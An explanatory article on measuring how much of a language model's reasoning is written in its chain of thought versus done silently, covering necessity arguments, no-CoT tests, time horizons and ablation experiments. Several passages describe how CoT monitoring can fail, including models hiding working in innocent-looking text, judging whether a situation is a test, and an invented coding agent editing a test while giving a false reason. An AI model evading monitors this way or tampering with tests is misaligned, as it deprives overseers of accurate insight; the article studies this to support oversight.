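# Measuring how much of a language model's reasoning is written out and how much stays silent

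## What counts as written-out reasoning, and what a share of it could mean

Many language models write out a long stretch of working, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they give an answer. Researchers call the reasoning that passes through this text, where a person could read it, externalized reasoning. The rest is silent reasoning, which takes place in numbers that the model's network computes internally and never turns into words. Papers also call it latent, opaque or invisible reasoning. AI companies check on their models by reading the chain of thought, usually with a second model, so they have a practical interest in how much of the reasoning appears there.

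### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, a design that *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes in four parts. The first part turns each token into a list of numbers (an embedding), and the second adds information about the token's position. The third is a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step lets every position take in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward step transforms each position's numbers separately. The fourth part converts the numbers at the final position into a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary.

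A forward pass is one run of the network from input to next token, and the activations are the numbers computed along the way. The software picks a token, appends it to the input and runs the network again. If $S_k$ is the text after $k$ passes and $M$ is the model, then $S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$, where $\oplus$ means "append".

A chain of thought is a long run of such passes before the answer starts. People first got models to produce one with instructions like "let's think step by step". Developers now train models to do it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from an industry body, describes the most advanced models as trained to "think out loud". In that training, developers usually base the reward on the final answer alone, so the reasoning text can contain things that training would remove from the answer, such as a plan to cheat.

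### Why long work has to pass through text

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that a transformer must write out some of its reasoning on hard enough tasks. Within a forward pass, information moves up from layer to layer and, through attention, across to later positions, but never back down. Suppose a 60-layer network computes an intermediate result in layer 40. Later positions can use that result only from layer 41 onwards, which leaves 20 layers for any computation that builds on it. For all 60 layers to process the result, the model has to write it as a token, which then becomes input to the first layer.

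The software that serves these models keeps activations from earlier positions in a cache, so text isn't the only thing that survives from one pass to the next. But the cache only saves time. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) points out that it holds nothing the model couldn't recompute from the tokens.

Li and colleagues proved a formal version of the argument, in which the number of layers caps how many steps a transformer can do one after another without a chain of thought, and writing out $T$ steps raises that cap to $T$. Transformers with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision that answer directly can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can handle however long the input grows. With $T$ tokens of reasoning, and an embedding that grows with the logarithm of the input length, they can compute anything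 that a circuit of $T$ logic gates can. However, a chain whose length grows only logarithmically with the input leaves these models inside AC⁰, and *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) likewise finds that logarithmic chains add little while linear ones add real power on sequential problems.

Tracking five cups through a long series of shuffles is this kind of sequential problem. When Li and colleagues trained transformers on such tasks, models that answered directly either needed great depth or failed, while models with a chain of thought succeeded once their depth passed a small threshold. The claim that no fixed-depth model can do the cups task directly depends on conjectures that complexity theorists believe but haven't proved. The argument applies only to tasks with a long series of steps that each depend on earlier ones. A transformer does a great many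 computations in parallel in a single pass, so a task that is hard for people can need no written reasoning if its parts don't depend on one another.

The argument also assumes an ordinary transformer, which now has to be checked for each model. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, a design that runs the same layers several times before producing a token. Looping lengthens the silent chain by an amount that depends on the number of loops. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If that is right, the model still has to write out very long reasoning as tokens.

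None of this makes the tokens readable. Korbak and colleagues add the separate, empirical claim that models tend to use words roughly as people do because they learn from human text first. They also distinguish the necessity of thinking out loud from a mere propensity to do so. A model may write out steps it could have done silently, and a monitor can catch misbehaviour in them, but this propensity can fade under training that rewards short text or when the model detects that someone is reading. They say it is unclear how much of the existing success of monitoring comes from each.

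### Needed, faithful, useful

Papers on chain of thought often slide between three properties. Text is *needed* if the model can't reach the answer without it. It is *faithful* if it truly describes how the model got there. It is *useful to a monitor* if it lets the monitor predict something about the model's behaviour that the monitor is looking for. Each can hold without the other two:

- **Needed only.** Levy and colleagues use the Catalan numbers, a sequence (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42) in which each entry depends on all the earlier ones. They imagine a program that adds 10 to whatever it writes and subtracts 10 when it reads it back, so the page shows 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. The program can't reach 42 without those entries, but someone who takes them at face value gets every one wrong.
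- **Faithful only.** An invented case: a model writes "7 × 8 is 56, from the times table", and that is indeed where the 56 came from. It would have given 56 without writing anything. And an overseer who wants to know whether the model will pad the invoice later on learns nothing from the sentence.
- **Useful only.** Also invented: a coding agent writes that a test is out of date and that it will edit the test. The real cause of the edit is that its program fails the test, and it would have made the edit without writing a word. The stated reason is false, but a monitor reading it still learns that the agent is about to tamper with the test.

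Real models show the same gaps. Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint swayed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Those rates indicate poor faithfulness, but the questions were easy enough that the models didn't need to write out their reasoning. Written reasoning might still have been more faithful on questions that required it.

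Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested that hope in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They gave an open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, patient records and asked it to pick one of ten thyroid conditions. They kept the cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of the right diagnosis without reasoning, then deleted one line of the record at a time. If the model is right at rate $p_1$ with the line and $p_0$ without it, then the line contributed to at least $(p_1 - p_0)/p_1$ of its correct answers. This assumes that, when the line is present, the model gets answers right without the line's help at a rate no higher than $p_0$. The share was at least 19% for the patient's sex and at least 24% for a field labelled "query on thyroxine". The model almost never gave either as a factor in its written reasoning.

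They think this happens because "needed" can mean three different things. The text may be needed for the answer, it may be needed for handling the particular thing the monitor cares about, or the model may have to spend many forward passes in a row mainly on that thing. They expect monitoring to become reliable only under the third condition, which is the strictest. The thyroid failures appear to meet the second. When Bürger and colleagues kept the reasoning fixed and added the patient's sex only at the end, the answer moved by about 7% of the full effect. So most of the influence went through the reasoning, even though a reader couldn't see it there.

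Written-out reasoning can also fail to help a monitor in several ways. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) lists text that lacks the needed information, text that contains it in a form nobody can follow, and monitors that misjudge clear text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores legibility and coverage separately for much the same reason.

### Why there is no total to divide

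All of a language model's computing happens in its activations, including the part that passes through text, because activations produce every written token. Similarly, a person doing long multiplication on paper does all of the arithmetic in their head, including the steps they write down. Written and silent reasoning are therefore not separate shares that add up to 100%, such as 70% in text and 30% silent.

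Counting words doesn't measure how much of a model's reasoning is written out. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) note in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* that a forward pass involves billions of computations and ends in a single token. For Bürger and colleagues, a complete account of the influences on an answer would amount to a transcript of the whole pass. Levy and colleagues imagine a second Catalan program that gets the same answer with half the text, because it computes two entries at a time and writes down only one. Text can also help a model without carrying any reasoning that a person could read. Baherwani and colleagues found that filler tokens, fixed strings with no information about the problem, raised some models' accuracy by up to 13 percentage points.

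Causal shares don't always add up to 100% either. Suppose a model works out an answer both in text and silently, and either route is enough. Deleting only the text or blocking only the silent route doesn't change the answer, so each route gets a share of zero. If the model needs both routes, removing either one prevents it from reaching the answer, so each gets a share of 100% and the total is 200%.

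So a measurement has to pick a narrower quantity. Four are available, in four different units:

| Quantity | How to get it | What the number is | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance lost without text | Give the same problems with and without written reasoning | Points of accuracy, or a fraction of successes | Whether the content of the text helped, or just the extra computation |
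| Causal effect passing through text | Change the question while holding the text fixed, or the reverse, and see how far the answer moves | A change in the probability of an answer, split into an indirect effect (through the text) and a direct one | Whether a reader could spot the influence in the text |
| Moment the answer is settled | Cut the text off at successive points and force an answer, or train a small classifier (a probe) to read the answer from the activations | A position in the text | Whether the later text checks the answer or merely decorates it |
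| Ceiling set by the architecture | Find the longest chain of dependent steps between outputs that people can read | A number of steps | How much of that room a trained model uses |

Bürger and colleagues needed the first three for a single diagnosis task. They started the model's reply with "The final answer is:" and read its probabilities, changed the record while keeping the reasoning fixed, and forced an early answer at 20 evenly spaced points. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculate the fourth from the network's design, so it needs no test questions, but the user has to decide which outputs count as readable.

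Even the simplest of these can give different percentages from the same scores, depending on the denominator. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 problems with written reasoning, but only 36 in a no-CoT test, where it must answer at once. The loss is 54 points, or 60% of its successes (54/90). Now suppose the questions were multiple choice with four options, so that pure guessing scores 25. The model then beats guessing by 65 points with reasoning and by 11 without it, and the same loss is 83% of what it achieves beyond guessing (54/65). A report that gives either percentage without the raw scores and the guessing rate is therefore hard to use. Both percentages measure how much of the model's success on these problems is lost when written reasoning is forbidden in this way, not the share of its reasoning that happens in text.

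### Is reasoning silent by default?

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, wants the field to treat silent reasoning as its normal object of study and the text as a partial window onto it. The paper separates the meaning of the visible text, the path of hidden states that carries intermediate commitments, and the sheer amount of step-by-step computation. A chain of thought usually changes all of these at once. Each gives rise to a hypothesis about what does the work:

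- **H1, hidden states.** Commitments should form in the activations before the text states them, or without the text ever stating them, and interventions on activations should change the reasoning even where the text is incomplete or wrong.
- **H2, visible text.** Editing the content of the text should be the most powerful way to change the answer, and the model shouldn't settle on an answer much before the text does.
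- **H0, computation alone.** Any other way of spending the same amount of computation should bring most of the same gain, whatever the text contains.

Wang reads the literature as favouring H1. Researchers have used hidden states to predict whether an answer will be correct before the model writes it, and have improved reasoning without a chain of thought by adjusting a few internal features. H0 explains the filler results but not why particular internal states matter so much.

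Wang also compared the best text-based, activation-based and computation-based methods on three models, with equal compute. Activation methods beat the runner-up by 1.9 points on GSM8K-Platinum (school mathematics). Text methods led by 2.3 points on HotpotQA, a question-answering set that Wang arranged so that retrieval depended on a written plan, and extra computation led by 3.4 points on harder, search-heavy mathematics. No method clearly won on code writing. The margins are modest, and the pattern supports a default with large exceptions more than it supports the claim in the paper's title.

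Comparing damaged text with damaged activations is more informative. Showing that activations affect the answer would prove little by itself, because activations also produce the text. On GSM8K-Platinum, keeping the relevant hidden states and corrupting the text scored 4.9 points higher than keeping the text and removing the hidden states. On HotpotQA, the first condition scored 1.9 points lower than the second.

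The best argument for the other side is that text can be constitutive, meaning part of the reasoning and not a report on it. Wang grants this for systems that force the answer to depend on a written trace, for instance by passing the trace to a separate logic solver. Designers built that dependence into those systems, but the necessity argument suggests that it also arises when nobody designs it. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person at a whiteboard whose memory resets every ten seconds and who may add one word each time. The writing on the board is part of that person's reasoning, even if an outsider would misread it.

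Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) report the experiment that best fits this picture in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*. They trained a small model to write out long multiplication, then overwrote single numbers in its working. When they changed a carry from 2 to 4 in 8493 × 7, the model wrote 59471 instead of 59451, so it used the altered carry rather than the one it had computed. Swapping one number for another leaves the amount of computation about the same, so H0 does not easily explain the result. The experiment is also close to the kind of test that Wang says H2 would need.

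This evidence is limited because the model had 1.5 billion parameters and special training for the task. It also sometimes ignored the altered number, as when it multiplied by 1 and copied the other factor. Zhu and colleagues also replaced the written digits with numerical vectors, and accuracy on multiplication hardly changed. The model needed somewhere to store the intermediate values, but they did not have to be in a form people could read.

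The invented model's 54 lost points can't distinguish between the three hypotheses, because all of them predict a loss when the text is forbidden. Forbidding it removes the content and the computation that came with it, and also cuts short whatever computation was developing in the hidden states. The hypotheses make different predictions about what happens when the text stays but someone changes a number in it, or when someone replaces the text with filler of the same length.

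## Testing what a model can do without writing anything

The usual first measurement is a no-chain-of-thought (no-CoT) test, in which the model must answer without writing out its reasoning, though this can't settle which hypothesis is right. The test requires only questions and the model's replies, so outsiders can run it on a commercial model whose activations they can't see. The model has to do all its reasoning in the few forward passes that read the question and produce the answer.

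### Running the test

1. Choose tasks with answers that are short and easy to check, such as a number or the letter of an option. A long answer gives the model more forward passes and somewhere to put its working. Run the same tasks with reasoning allowed as well, to confirm that the model can do them and that the answer key is right.
2. Switch reasoning off, using the developer's setting if there is one, and take phrases like "think step by step" out of the prompt.
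3. Put several solved examples before the real question, each with a bare answer and no working.
4. Start the model's reply with "Answer:", so that the next token has to belong to the answer.
5. Cap the output at slightly more than the length of the longest correct answer.
6. Read the replies for reasoning that has leaked into the answer, into comments in code, or into tool calls (the commands a model sends to other software).

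The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt used most of this recipe in December 2025, in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*. Greenblatt told each model to answer immediately and showed it ten solved problems as earlier turns of the conversation. Anthropic's models let the user write the first words of the reply, so Greenblatt started it with "Answer:" and, for models without that feature, put "Answer:" at the end of the question. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of 907 fairly easy competition problems this way, about half the 91% it solved when it could first write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. The answers weren't multiple choice, so lucky guesses hardly affect these figures.

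If a model ignores the instruction to answer directly and starts explaining, it can hit the cap in step 5 before it gives an answer. It is then marked wrong, even if it could have answered without the explanation. A tester should therefore report how many replies the cap cut off.

It is much harder to stop a model from writing out its reasoning when the task involves code or tool use. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, summarises *Think Fast*, a larger study that the three published in June 2026 with 18 co-authors, including Greenblatt. For one set of command-line tasks, the prompt banned all text outside tool calls, comments in the code, and planning inside print statements and string variables. A model could still lay out its steps in code that never runs. The main results use only tasks with short answers, which take only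 a few forward passes to generate.

### Models that reason when told not to

Telling a model not to reason often doesn't work. Singh, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, gave 500 school word problems to Qwen3-4B Thinking, a small open-weight model trained to reason in writing. They told it to answer directly, but it wrote an average of 575 tokens (median 490.5), with a limit of 1,024.

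Part of the cause is this model's prompt template, which opens a reasoning block after every question, before the model has produced any tokens. Singh and colleagues got around this by filling the block with a finished thought ("Okay, I think I have finished thinking.") and then closing it. On the 50 questions of their main analysis, the median reply fell to 6 tokens. Qwen3-4B Instruct, which has the same architecture and pre-training, followed the instruction without this workaround.

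Closing the block isn't enough by itself. When Singh and colleagues also tried it on yes-or-no questions that require several facts, with a prompt that neither asked for working nor forbade it, the Thinking model wrote a median of 1,012 tokens after the closed block. The instruction is also weak by itself, but the two work together.

Some models have a switch between "think" and "no-think" modes, but no-think mode is not a reliable no-CoT test, because the model can still write out its reasoning. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen3-8B in no-think mode wrote an average of 4,062 tokens on problems from AIME, a hard American high-school contest, compared with 11,394 in think mode. A second model, used as a judge, found reasoning in 92–100% of the no-think replies from three sizes of Qwen3. This reasoning appeared in the visible answer instead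 of the separate thinking block, and included words like "wait". However, the paper's sample question includes a request to reason step by step, which may partly explain the result. *Path-Lock Expert* (April 2026) still describes the problem as common in models with such a switch. It attributes the problem partly to network weights that the two modes share, and argues for separating the modes inside the network.

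Leaked reasoning can make a model look much better at silent work than it is. Wang and colleagues trained several versions of one base model. One version, which could switch between think and no-think modes, scored 86% on a standard mathematics set in think mode and 77% in no-think mode, which suggests that forbidding reasoning lowers the score by 9 points. But its no-think replies averaged 2,971 tokens. A version trained only on direct answers averaged 430 tokens and scored 53%, which suggests a drop closer to 33 points. Some of the gap between 77% and 53% may come from the different training data. Replies of 430 tokens also leave room for a worked solution, so even 53% is probably too high for a model that has to answer at once.

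### Turning a score into human minutes

A no-CoT accuracy of 45% depends on how hard the problems were, and the same model would score lower on harder ones. To put results on a common scale, researchers borrow a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) defined the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks at which a model succeeds in half of its attempts. They applied it to models that could write and use tools. The no-CoT time horizon is the same measure for a model that can't write out any reasoning.

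The calculation needs two numbers for every task: how long a person takes, and how often the model succeeds. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the analyst fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of human time, then reads off the time at which the curve crosses 50%. If $t$ is the human time in minutes, the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b\log_2 t)}}$$

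where $a$ sets how well the model does on one-minute tasks and $b$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The probability is one half when the exponent is zero, so $a = b\log_2 t$ and the horizon is $t_{50} = 2^{a/b}$.

Suppose a fit gives $a = 1.6$ and $b = 1$. The horizon is $2^{1.6}$, or about 3 minutes. The model succeeds on 83% of one-minute tasks. For 12-minute tasks, $\log_2 12$ is about 3.58, so the exponent is about 1.98 and the success rate is $1/(1 + e^{1.98})$, or about 12%. For one-hour tasks, the success rate is about 1%.

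Two models can have the same horizon but different slopes. With $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.5$, the horizon is still about 3 minutes, but success is 27% on 12-minute tasks and 10% on one-hour tasks. For an overseer concerned about what a model might occasionally manage to do silently, the second model is much more worrying than the first. Anyone who reports a horizon should therefore also give $a$ and $b$, or at least the task times at which success is 80% and 10%.

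Multiple-choice scores need a correction for guessing before the fit, because the fitted curve falls towards zero, while guessing on four-option questions is right a quarter of the time. The usual correction subtracts the guessing rate from the score and divides by one minus the guessing rate. A score of 36% on four-option questions becomes $(0.36 - 0.25)/(1 - 0.25)$, or about 15%.

A three-minute horizon refers to how long people take to do a task, not how long the model thinks, since the model usually answers within seconds. The horizon depends on which people do the task and what equipment they use, as the next two measurements show.

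### Three minutes, and how fast it is growing

Greenblatt made the first measurement of this kind in December 2025 and put Claude Opus 4.5 at about 3.5 minutes on competition mathematics. Opus 4.5 itself, with reasoning switched on, estimated how long each problem would take a median AIME qualifier, a strong high-school mathematician; nobody timed people solving the problems. METR had measured the same model at 4 hours 49 minutes with written reasoning, but on software tasks and with tools, so the roughly 80-fold gap reflects those differences as well as the written reasoning.

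*Think Fast* tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on over 30,000 questions. Ward and colleagues drew the questions from 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, knowledge, tool use and safety-related subjects such as reasoning about scheming. To determine how long a person would take, they used existing data where available, ran small trials for some other benchmarks, and had Claude Opus 4.7 estimate the rest after showing it examples of real human times. They assumed the person had a calculator, paper and pencil, which makes arithmetic quick for the person but not for the model.

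GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes, which put it among the leading models at the time of publication. The horizon had doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. The interval comes from repeating the calculation 10,000 times, each time with a new sample of benchmarks, questions and model runs, and with noise added to the human times. Separate fits for each subject gave doubling times of 246 to 387 days.

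They built a second scale that measures difficulty in reasoning tokens instead of human time. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, tried each question eight times, and the question's difficulty was the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a successful attempt. On this scale GPT-5.5's horizon is about 1,500 tokens, so it can directly answer about half of the questions for which o3-mini has to write that much. This scale is more relevant to monitoring, since it counts text that a monitor would otherwise have had to read. But it depends on how one model reasons, and it leaves out questions that o3-mini never solved, though Ward and colleagues say that models answering directly rarely solve those either.

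By comparison, Ward and colleagues use a doubling time of 182 days for METR's trend on software tasks, where models can write (the abstract of the original paper gives about seven months). In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported an even faster doubling, about every 3.6 months.

| Trend | Written reasoning | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
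|---|---|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues, human minutes | No | 373 days (167–691) | 2.0 times |
| Ward and colleagues, o3-mini tokens | No | 437 days (341–571) | 1.8 times |
| Kwa and colleagues, as *Think Fast* uses it | Yes | 182 days | 4.0 times |
| Kinniment and colleagues | Yes | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

The trends with and without written reasoning were roughly parallel until GPT-4 and then diverged. Ward and colleagues conclude that most of the gains since then came from externalized reasoning. That is probably right, but the comparison supports it less firmly than the point estimates suggest. The interval for human minutes extends down to 167 days and so includes the 182-day trend. The token interval excludes 182 days but ignores uncertainty in the token counts. The METR tasks also differ in kind. A model working on software can run its code, read the error and try again, and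 some of the gains with written reasoning come from getting better at that. Fitting both horizons on the same set of tasks would give a cleaner comparison.

The trend in what models can do without writing anything may also have changed since June. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's time horizon without written reasoning at probably 15–40 minutes, well above the roughly 7 minutes that *Think Fast* projected for 2028, and concludes that reliable measurements now need longer tasks.

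### Objections to the horizon

The lack of long tasks was already a problem in June. Critics noticed that in the short-answer set behind the main trend, every task longer than half an hour came from a single benchmark, where the model has to spot sabotage in records of what other AI agents did. The leading models did well on that benchmark, so Claude Opus 4.7, for example, was good at tasks of under a minute, poor at five-minute tasks and good again at one-hour tasks. A logistic curve doesn't fit that pattern because it can only fall as tasks get longer.

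The authors replied that their resampling already leaves out benchmarks at random, and that the noise in the human times pushes some other tasks past half an hour. They also reran the analysis with one benchmark removed at a time. The sabotage benchmarks had a strong influence, but removing any one of them didn't materially change the doubling time or its uncertainty. The wider set, with code writing and agent tasks, has about seven benchmarks above half an hour and gives a similar trend.

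This answers the objection better for the doubling time than for the horizons. Two of the sabotage benchmarks are closely related, so removing one leaves the other in place. The wider set raises the newest models' horizons, but it relies on the kinds of task in which leaked reasoning is hardest to rule out. Resampling also can't add kinds of task that nobody collected. For the leading models in *Think Fast*, the intervals ran from roughly 20 seconds to an hour.

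The odd shape may also arise because human time is a poor measure of how much silent reasoning a task requires. A person presumably needs an hour for a sabotage record mostly because it is long. A transformer reads the whole record in parallel, so the task may involve few steps that depend on one another, perhaps fewer than five minutes of algebra. If so, the one-hour result is weak evidence of how long a chain of reasoning the model can carry out silently, which is what the argument from network depth is about.

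Another complaint is that many of the human times are Claude's guesses. When the authors kept only questions with measured times, the doubling time was 349 days, close to the original 373, but the interval widened to 166–1,883 days, or about six months to five years.

Errors in human times affect the horizon much more than the trend. If Claude's estimates are all twice the true value, every model's horizon doubles but the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026) checked this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, using METR's data for models that can write. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would put a 3-minute horizon anywhere from 1.3 to 7 minutes. However, an error that grows or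 shrinks with task difficulty would change the doubling time. This could happen if the people timed on harder tasks are more skilled, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test for such an error without more data from METR.

Factual recall can also raise the measured horizon. A person may need three minutes to look up a date that a model has memorised and can give without reasoning. One critic gave the extreme example of a set in which a third of the benchmarks tested the birthdays of baseball players. If newer models had memorised them, the horizon would rise steeply and the interval would be tight, with no change in reasoning. Ward and colleagues accept that their set contains some factual recall and that the headline number is an imperfect measure of reasoning. They rely on having many questions that plainly need reasoning, and the similar growth rates across subjects give them some support.

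A better test would use questions that combine facts nobody is likely to have written down together. Greenblatt has used questions of this type. An example is "Which chemical element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age when he died?" The model has to retrieve 76 and then use it to retrieve osmium, without writing 76. Memorising each fact isn't enough, so success is much better evidence of silent steps.

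Contamination is a more serious form of the same problem, because the model may have seen the exact question and its answer during training. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 got 80–90% on well-known mathematics sets without any reasoning, and that its success was unrelated to the problems' difficulty. A model that is solving problems does worse on harder ones, so this result suggests that it remembered the answers. Anyone can easily run this check. Greenblatt then assembled the 907 problems from less familiar sources, mostly an American middle-school competition and Hungarian high-school competitions, and success did fall with difficulty. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* still says that contamination may materially affect the results. Ward and colleagues keep their datasets off the public internet to limit contamination, but this protects the scores of future models more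 than those of past models, because many of the underlying benchmarks were already public.

### Reading a failure and reading a success

If a model solves a task with written reasoning and fails without it, it may have needed the content of the text or the computation that came with it, and the test doesn't distinguish between them. It may also have been able to answer directly but handled the unusual format badly, as Ward and colleagues point out. Models trained to reason at length rarely have to answer in one token, so they may underperform when they do. Before calling the text necessary, a tester should try several prompts and sets of examples and use the best score.

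A rough way to find tasks that need written reasoning is to choose tasks far above the horizon. In the first worked example, that means one-hour tasks, where the model succeeds silently about 1% of the time, rather than five-minute tasks. The 50% threshold is convenient for comparing models but is a bad safety limit, because a model that succeeds silently 12% of the time has about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries.

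Even far above the horizon, the curve describes an average over tasks, and individual results can differ widely from it. One reader of *Think Fast* reported that GPT-5.5, without reasoning, couldn't reliably count down from a number below 100 while replacing multiples of 7 with a word, which a child can do. A tester can therefore use the horizon to choose candidates, but still has to run the no-CoT test on the particular task, as Bürger and colleagues did for their thyroid diagnoses.

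Success without text shows that a model can do the task silently, but not that it does so when it is free to write. Ward and colleagues say that they measure how much reasoning models could plausibly do without writing it out, not how much they do, and that some models write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. A model that multiplies two numbers correctly in a no-CoT test may still write out the carries in ordinary use, and may base its answer on what it wrote.

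The ability matters for oversight, though, even if the model seldom uses it, because an overseer cannot count on seeing in the text what the model can do silently. Ward and colleagues think reasoning that would take a human three minutes might be enough to decide whether to follow an instruction, judge whether a situation looks like a test, or choose among options already on the page. They doubt that it is enough for complex long-term plans, such as deciding to collude with other copies of the model.

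They describe their figure as a lower bound. Better prompting might raise it, and a model could also learn to hide its working in text that looks innocent, which a test that bans text would not detect. An agent could also build on its silent reasoning without using a secret code, because it acts hundreds of times in a row and can later read what each action left behind, such as a file name or a line of a program. If it reasoned silently for several minutes before each action and carried the results forward in ordinary-looking work, the total could be far more than a single-answer test would find.

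## Deleting, corrupting and replacing the written reasoning

In ablation tests, researchers delete, corrupt or replace part of a model's written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. This helps them find out whether the model needs the content of that reasoning or only the extra computation, which a no-CoT test leaves open. They have to write some of the reasoning on the model's behalf. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* that the leading proprietary models don't allow this, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models.

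### Four interventions from 2023

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced the tests that later work builds on. They used an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, from school science to algebra. For each question they collected 100 chains of thought, which averaged four sentences, and then intervened in four ways:

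1. Early answering: cut the chain after the first sentence, after the second, and so on, and ask for the answer each time.
2. Adding a mistake: have a language model rewrite one sentence with an error in it, delete everything after that sentence, and let the tested model continue to a new answer.
3. Paraphrasing: have a language model reword the opening of the chain without seeing the question, then let the tested model continue.
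4. Filler: replace the whole chain with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest chain, and ask for the answer.

One algebra question says that 30% of a population own a TV and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied these to get 7.2%. When the 24% in its written reasoning was changed to 20%, it computed 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. It used the altered figure even though the question still gave the correct one.

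Each intervention supports a different conclusion:

| Intervention | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the text short | The model couldn't finish silently from that point | The model could do without the rest, which may still have served as a check |
| Insert a mistake | The model used the altered text | The model ignored the mistake or repaired it, and only the continuation can show which |
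| Paraphrase | The wording mattered beyond its meaning, perhaps as a code or as a cautious style | The meaning was enough |
| Replace with filler (compared with no text) | If accuracy rises, extra tokens help whatever their content | Extra tokens alone don't help this model in this format |

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found that paraphrasing a model's written reasoning hardly changed its accuracy, so they saw no sign of a code hidden in the wording. Replacing the reasoning with filler gave no gain over answering without reasoning, and accuracy fell slightly on two of the question sets. For that model, the benefit of a chain of thought therefore came from its content, but how much the model depended on that content varied a great deal between question sets.

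### Turning the curve into one number

Early answering produces a curve. Let $x$ be the fraction of the text kept and $m(x)$ the share of chains for which the answer at that point matches the answer after the full text. Lanham and colleagues summarise the curve by the area above it, which they call the area over the curve (AOC):

$$\text{AOC} = 1 - \int_0^1 m(x)\,dx$$

Suppose every chain has four sentences. The answers match 40% of the time with no text, 50% after one sentence, 70% after two, 90% after three and 100% after all four. With straight lines between these points, the area under the curve is 0.70 and the AOC is 0.30. If the text never changed an answer, the AOC would be zero. The AOC can't get close to 1 on multiple-choice questions, because some guesses match by chance. When chains differ in length, Lanham and colleagues compute the AOC for each length and take a weighted average.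 They score the mistake test the same way, with $x$ as the fraction of text before the mistake.

| Question set | AOC, early answering | AOC, added mistakes | Accuracy without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% → 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% → 43% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% → 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% → 96% |

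The LogiQA row shows that written reasoning can influence answers without improving them. Presumably the reasoning changed about as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right. This influence would barely show up as a drop in accuracy in a no-CoT test, so it's worth running both tests.

The AOC also doesn't show the shape of the curve. An AOC of 0.30 fits both the gradual example above and a model whose answers match 40% of the time through the first half of the text and always after that. Averaging can also make a sudden change look gradual. In the thyroid task, Bürger and colleagues found that the probability of the right diagnosis mostly jumped at one point in single chains, although the average rose steadily over the reasoning. A tester should therefore keep the individual curves.

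Lanham and colleagues also found that, on seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, reasoning changed the answer less often for easier sums and for larger models. They describe this as larger models producing less faithful reasoning. It would be safer to say that larger models could do more of these tasks silently, since Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not independently observe what the models were computing.

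### Reasoning models repair the damage

Current reasoning models can write chains of hundreds of sentences and often return to earlier steps, so their reasoning looks very different from a four-sentence chain. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the chains of nine open-weight reasoning models at five points, from a tenth to nine tenths of the way through. Their seven edits included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia, random characters and a paraphrase. After each edit, they let the model continue eight times and counted a success if at least five of the answers were right. Most models recovered from nearly all the edits.

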